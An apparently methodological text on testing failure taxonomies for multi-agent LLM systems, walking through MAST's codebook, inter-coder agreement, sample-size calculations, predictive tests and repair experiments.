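Changing the model can matter more for other failures. Wu and colleagues ranked failure modes by their combined frequency in three small Qwen models and compared this ranking with that of a much larger Qwen model. The rank correlation was 0.91 (1 means identical order), and the two lists shared nine of their ten most common failure modes. When they used the ranking from small Llama models to predict the large Qwen model's ranking, the correlation fell to 0.46 and the lists shared four of ten. If the rankings covered the 20 standard categories, two random top tens would share five on average.

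## How would one test a taxonomy from start to finish?

Testing what a category predicts comes late in the procedure, because the result is hard to interpret if the definitions were still changing or the coders knew how the runs had ended. The procedure has eight steps, from stating the intended use to publishing the results.

MAST, the list of fourteen failure modes for multi-agent systems, is a good taxonomy to test from start to finish. Cemri, Pan and colleagues derived it from about 150 traces of five systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), then had a judge model label 1,642 traces from seven systems. They published the traces, the labels and the judge, so outsiders can check much of the work. Other teams have since applied MAST to their own agents.

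### State the intended use

The first step is to write down which decision the labels will inform, for which systems, and what result would count against the taxonomy. A team might write that it will use the categories to choose repairs for coding systems whose agents share one conversation. It might then commit to keeping a category only if outsiders agree on it with a kappa of at least 0.60 and the repair matched to it fixes at least ten percentage points more failures than the best general repair.

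Cemri and colleagues propose several uses for MAST, including as a shared vocabulary, a way to compare systems, and a debugging tool that guides repairs. They don't say how well it must perform in any of them. They do say that MAST isn't exhaustive, so finding a failure it omits doesn't refute it, though users should know how much it omits.

Li and colleagues estimated this by mapping their own 65 types of failure onto MAST. They found no counterpart for 63% of the failures from GitHub or 67% of those from papers, while every MAST mode matched at least one of their types. The comparison is a little unfair to MAST as a list for multi-agent systems, because nearly half of the GitHub failures came from outside conditions such as an unavailable tool. The estimate also depends on who judges the fit. When Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST couldn't express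 39 of them, whereas their mapping had suggested 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32.

The statement of use should also exclude systems in which some modes can't occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three MAST modes (lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Cemri and colleagues argue in their 2026 follow-up that no fixed list can anticipate failures specific to one role or subject. The taxonomies they generated for six domains overlapped by only 14% on average.

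### Freeze the codebook

Once the use is clear, the team gives the codebook a version number and stops changing it. Any later change creates a new version, which the team must test on new traces. Li and colleagues did this well. After freezing their taxonomy, they repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026, found 12 further studies, and coded the 69 failures in them separately from the main dataset.

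MAST's best-known agreement figure comes from before its definitions were final. In each of three rounds, three experts independently labelled five traces, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Kappa, measured on the labels from before discussion, averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. But the experts had helped to write the definitions, and the traces came from the collection that the team had already read to build the taxonomy. They also stopped once agreement was high. Agreement on five traces varies a lot by chance, so stopping at a high figure tends to select a round in which chance raised agreement.

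Other teams have copied this procedure. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled and revised over five rounds before reaching agreement of 0.85. Figures like these show that people who have worked on a codebook together can learn to apply it consistently, which is useful to know before a real test begins.

Cemri and colleagues then tested MAST with fixed definitions on two systems they hadn't used to build it, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79, which is better evidence than the 0.88 and only slightly lower. But the test probably included only six traces, because the published human labels cover 21 and 15 of those belong to the earlier rounds.

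### Draw fresh failures and successes

The next step is to draw a random sample of runs from the systems and tasks named in the statement of use, excluding any runs used to write the codebook. The sample should include successful runs as well as failed ones. Whoever prepares it should remove each run's final score and, if possible, the model's name.

Cemri and colleagues chose the systems for their first 150 traces to be as varied as possible, which helps to discover failure modes but not to estimate how common they are. Their larger dataset includes successful runs and covers programming, mathematics and general tasks, but the rates still depend heavily on the task. With the same agents and model, the judge found 0.53 system-design failures per run on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so anyone using a current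 model should measure the rates again.

### How many coded failures are enough?

Overall kappa needs far fewer cases than kappa for one rare category. Suppose a category applies to 5% of failures, two coders each use it at that rate, and their true kappa is 0.70. Expected agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so observed agreement is 0.905 + 0.70 × 0.095 = 0.9715. Using the standard error for Cohen's kappa, the number of failures needed for a 95% margin of error of 0.10 either way is

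n = [1.96 × √(0.9715 × 0.0285) / (0.095 × 0.10)]² ≈ 1,180

| Share of failures with the category | Failures needed for ±0.10 | Failures needed for ±0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 | 49 |
| 20% | 326 | 82 |
| 10% | 606 | 152 |
| 5% | 1,180 | 295 |
| 2% | 2,900 | 730 |

In each of the three rarest cases, a margin of 0.10 takes about 60 examples of the category, which is an easier number to plan with. The formula is approximate, but it fits a real case well. For Beesetty's 121 solutions, with a category that applied to about 41% of them and a kappa of 0.659, it gives a margin of 0.14. Beesetty's bootstrap interval ran from 0.514 to 0.785, a half-width of about 0.14.

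Coding 1,180 failures would take nearly 4,900 person-hours at the pace of the coders who labelled failed software fixes for Liu, Liu and colleagues. A team can save time by accepting a wider margin or by asking coders about only one or two categories.

It can also use a judge model to find likely examples. Suppose the judge flags 250 of 5,000 runs. People could code 100 of the flagged runs and 200 of the rest, then weight the results to match the original proportions. Each coded run from the unflagged group would represent about 24 runs, so a single failure the judge missed would shift the estimate noticeably. The unflagged sample therefore can't be very small.

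These numbers are based on the assumption that failures are independent. To allow for failures that share a source, Li and colleagues resampled whole code repositories. The repository that contributed the most failures supplied 8.9% of the GitHub failures in their sample.

MAST's 21 human-coded traces are far too few to estimate kappa for each mode. A mode that occurs in 5% of traces has a 34% chance of appearing in none of them.

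### Have outsiders code the runs blind

At least two people who had no part in building the taxonomy should code every run in the sample, using only the written codebook. They can practise first on traces outside the sample. They should record every label that applies and mark one as primary, and they should be able to answer "can't tell" or report a faulty task. The researchers should calculate agreement before the coders discuss anything, as Chen and colleagues did.

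Coders need the same instructions for successful and failed runs, because a list of possible failures can make them too suspicious. In an experiment in their 2026 follow-up, Cemri and colleagues asked a model to predict whether runs had succeeded. Its accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.24 when it had to check each run against the taxonomy one code at a time, because it predicted failure even for successful runs.

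Nobody has published a test of this kind for MAST, with outsiders working only from the text. The published evidence on its judge model is more detailed:

| Judge model's instructions | Accuracy | Share of human-marked failures found | Share of its labels that people had also marked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

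The examples helped a great deal, so anyone who reuses the judge should include them. Even with them, it missed nearly a quarter of the failures that people had marked. The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 15% of the decisions should have been "yes". These figures pool all fourteen modes, so the judge could be excellent at detecting repeated steps and very poor at detecting withheld information, and the table would not show it. There is some reason to suspect such differences, because when Pitre and colleagues asked models to apply their own taxonomy directly to whole debates, the results varied greatly between labels and were especially weak for the narrow ones.

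An outside team has since checked a MAST judge on its own runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller to decide when a cheap model should consult a stronger one, and had a judge label more than 1,600 failed runs with MAST. In the software tasks, the controller's most common remaining failure, at 58%, was that the cheap model ignored the advice. This suggests working on how the cheap model uses advice as well as on when it asks for it.

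People matched the judge's primary label in 35 of 40 runs, so the true rate of agreement is probably between 74% and 95%. But they matched it in only seven of the ten runs that used the new controller, and most of the disagreements involved "ignored agent input" and "incorrect verification", the two modes on which the finding depends. Sowietzki and colleagues also checked by hand that the advice had reached the cheap model, which makes the finding more credible than the label alone would.

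*CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for cooperating coding agents, follows a procedure similar to MAST's and reports 48 matches in 50 runs, with an interval of 86% to 99%. Giving the interval is good practice, but neither check corrects for chance agreement, which could be high if one label is very common.

### Check for overlap

With labels from people and a judge for the same runs, a team can run the two-method test and draw up a confusion table.

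Cemri and colleagues report correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between MAST's three broad divisions, and conclude that the divisions capture distinct aspects of failure. Correlations between individual modes reach 0.63. They acknowledge that a judge may confuse modes with similar symptoms, and that missing information could result from an agent withholding it, ignoring it or losing track of the conversation. All these correlations come from one labelling method, so they can't show that the modes are distinct.

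Some correlations between modes will also be low because some modes are rare. In 400 of the published runs, which used two open-weight models, the judge found withheld information twice and a mismatch between reasoning and action 147 times. Even if both runs with withheld information also had the mismatch, the correlation would be only 0.09.

Pooling different systems can cause the opposite error. Each of the two open-weight models ran in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems that imitate a software company, with 100 runs per combination. Across the four combinations, the judge found lost conversation history in 1, 0, 46 and 23 runs, and conversation resets in 2, 0, 50 and 9. Even if the two modes were unrelated within every combination, they would correlate at about 0.26 across all 400 runs, because one combination had a lot of both. One should therefore calculate correlations within each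 system and then average them.

MAST's 21 human-labelled traces are too few to settle the matter, since a correlation based on 21 traces has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. But MAST's traces are public, so another team could have people label a few hundred of them and run the test without collecting new ones.

### Test a prediction stated beforehand

The team should write down its predictions before anyone links the labels to outcomes. Otherwise, with fourteen modes to look through, one or two will probably seem related to the outcomes just by chance.

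Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling the judge how the runs had ended. They published percentages but no counts, so the counts below are inferred. ChatDev's percentages are all multiples of 10 for successes and of 5 for failures, while MetaGPT's fit twelfths for successes and eighteenths for failures. The simplest explanation is that ChatDev had 10 successes and 20 failures, and MetaGPT had 12 and 18. Both add up to 30, the number of human-checked runs published for each system.

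| Failure mode | 22 successful runs | 38 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task specification | 6 | 8 |
| Repeats a step | 4 | 8 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 4 |
| Reasoning and action don't match | 2 | 6 |
| No or incomplete verification | 3 | 3 |
| Incorrect verification | 4 | 10 |
| Fails to ask for clarification; drifts off task (each) | 2 | 2 |
| Loses conversation history; resets conversation; withholds information; stops too early (each) | 0 | 2 |
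| Disobeys its role; ignores another agent (each) | 0 | 0 |

Cemri and colleagues single out being unaware of termination conditions and withholding information as likely to be fatal, because both appear almost exclusively in failed runs. But most of the runs failed, so a few labels could easily all fall in failed runs by chance. By a one-sided exact test, the probability of this is about 0.15 for the four termination labels and 0.40 for the two cases of withheld information. No other mode separates failed from successful runs more convincingly. Disobeying the task was slightly more common in successful runs (27%) than in failed ones (21%).

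Because fourteen modes were examined, the result for termination would be convincing only if there were about 13 termination labels and all of them fell in failed runs. At four labels per 60 runs, that would take roughly 200 runs. The comparison is a reasonable source of hypotheses, and including successful runs was the right choice, since many studies leave them out.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) was a chance to test those hypotheses on 310 new traces from an agent that investigates computer outages. Three of its seven authors had also worked on MAST. The paper again lists being unaware of termination conditions as fatal, which supports the earlier suggestion, but it gives no counts.

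Their results for incorrect verification are confusing. They call it the strongest predictor of failure for all three models they studied, but later list it among problems from which agents can recover. The 2025 study had classed it as non-fatal. Writing a prediction in advance would have required them to specify how much more common the mode should be in failed runs.

Sebin and colleagues also found step repetition in over 90% of the successful runs by one model, Kimi-K2. They explain that an agent often has to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. But MAST defines the mode as "unnecessary" repetition, so either the judge did not apply that condition or the codebook needs a rule that excludes monitoring. An engineer who blocked all repeated queries could make this agent worse.

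Repairs are a stronger test than a comparison of existing runs. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev. The first rewrote the agents' roles so that only a superior could end a discussion, and told the checking agents to consider unusual cases. The second let the work loop back for revision until a "chief technology officer" agent approved it. Of 32 programming tasks, ChatDev solved 8 (25.0%) without the changes, 11 (34.4%) with the first and 13 (40.6%) with the second. Even if the second change gained five tasks and lost none, the two-sided p-value would be 0.06. On HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, the corresponding rates were 89.6%, 90.3% and 91.5%.

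The results for AG2, a framework in which agents discuss mathematics problems, have stronger statistical support. Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times on 200 problems.

| Version of AG2 | Accuracy with GPT-4 (%) | Accuracy with GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| Clearer prompt with a verification section | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50 | 88.83 |

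The clearer prompt helped both models by about five points. Splitting the work among three agents helped GPT-4o almost as much but made no significant difference with GPT-4 (p = 0.4).

Neither experiment included a repair chosen without the taxonomy. Many engineers would tell agents to check their work even if they had never read a trace. The looping version of ChatDev could also use more model calls, which might help even if the diagnosis were wrong. The changes also reduced failures across various modes. A repair aimed at verification should reduce verification failures more than others, so a general decline suggests that the systems improved overall.

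The follow-up partly fills this gap. Cemri and colleagues compared feedback based on MAST with feedback that used no taxonomy:

| Task | No taxonomy (%) | MAST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software, with pauses for the agent to review its work | 60 | 68 |
| Searching for a better agent design, tested on olympiad problems | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| Choosing the best of five attempts, agent 1 | 71.2 | 68.5 |
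| Choosing the best of five attempts, agent 2 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Choosing the best of five attempts, agent 3 | 86.5 | 88.8 |

MAST did better in four of the five comparisons. The software result is weak evidence by itself, since it is a difference of four tasks out of 50 in a single run, but the overall pattern suggests that MAST may be useful as a checklist. The comparisons don't show that each failure mode corresponds to a specific repair, because the agent or judge received the whole list.

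To test that, a team could take failed runs labelled "incorrect verification" and randomly assign each to an added verification step, the best general repair, or a plain rerun. The plain rerun is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any repair. The team would do the same with failed runs that lack the label, to see whether the verification step has a larger advantage for labelled runs. If the team expected the verification step to rescue 50% of labelled runs and the general repair 30%, it would need about 93 labelled runs for each repair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more runs to show that the advantage is larger for labelled runs than for unlabelled ones.

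### Keep, merge or drop

Decisions about categories should follow rules that the team wrote down with its minimum results. These would suit a taxonomy for reporting rates and choosing repairs:

| Result on fresh runs | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for outsiders' kappa is above the minimum, and the category passes the overlap test | Keep it for reporting rates |
| In addition, its matched repair beats the best general repair by the required margin | Keep it for choosing repairs |
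| People agree with one another but not with the judge | Keep the category, rewrite the judge's instructions, and don't publish the judge's rates yet |
| The interval for kappa includes the minimum | Collect more examples, and meanwhile report only the broader division |
| The whole interval is below the minimum | Rewrite the definition once and test it on new runs, then drop the category from reported rates if it fails again |
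| Coders confuse it with a neighbour, the two fail the overlap test, and the same repairs work about equally well for both | Merge them |
| It is reliable and distinct, but a large enough test finds no useful prediction | Stop using it to choose repairs |

Too small a sample can leave the result undecided. If the minimum kappa is 0.60, the observed kappa is 0.70 and the category is present in 5% of failures, 295 cases give an interval of 0.50 to 0.90, which extends below the minimum. Raising the lower end to 0.60 takes about 1,180 cases. A finding of "about equally well" also needs a large sample, because a small one will often miss a real difference.

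A category that fails these tests can still belong on a checklist if the failure it describes would be serious. For example, "deletes the user's files" should stay in a safety review even if it was too rare to measure.

Li and colleagues used simpler rules while building their taxonomy. They merged labels for the same mechanism, split labels that covered failures with different causes, warning signs or remedies, and kept only those that added something to a diagnosis. The rules are sensible for a draft, but they rely on the builders' judgement about remedies that nobody has tried.

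Cemri and colleagues didn't publish a kappa for any individual MAST mode, so all fourteen are undecided under the rules in the table. Withheld information may have to stay undecided. At a rate of two cases in 400 runs, a random sample would need about 12,000 runs to contain 60 examples. It would be more practical to report the mode as part of its broader division, "inter-agent misalignment".

### Publish results for each category

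The final table should have a row for every category, including those that failed the tests. Each row should give the numbers of successful and failed runs in which the category appears, the agreement between people with its interval, the agreement between people and the judge, the other category it most resembles, and the result of each prediction.

*Repair or Resample?* shows how to report agreement between coders. It gives Fleiss' kappa for each category. For the exact combination of categories, it reports a kappa of 0.574, with an interval of 0.535 to 0.612, and notes that all three coders agreed on 280 of 536 cases. It also names its weakest category, so readers know which result to distrust. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* similarly marks failures that require a judgement about the agent's own thinking as less certain than the rest.

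It should be clear what each percentage is a percentage of. MAST's published rates for its fourteen modes add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all labels, not of runs. Step repetition has a share of 15.7%, but it would be misleading to read that as "about one run in six". In the 400 runs with open-weight models, the judge found step repetition in 327, or 82%, though that rate isn't typical because those models were weaker than most in the dataset.

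The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Sowietzki and colleagues note that agents ignored another agent's input in 17.3% of their cases, compared with 1.9% in MAST's data. But their main analysis gives each failed run one primary label, whereas the 1.9% is a share of all labels from successful and failed runs. This failure may well be more common in a system built around giving advice, but we can't tell by how much from these two numbers.

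Beesetty recommends four inexpensive checks before anyone compares rates between models: reporting how often labels occur together, changing the order in which a classifier tests them, validating every coder on the same independent sample, and tracing systematic disagreements back to individual cases. The last check requires each coder's original labels, so the team should publish those along with the frozen codebook, the judge's exact instructions and model version, and a list of excluded runs.
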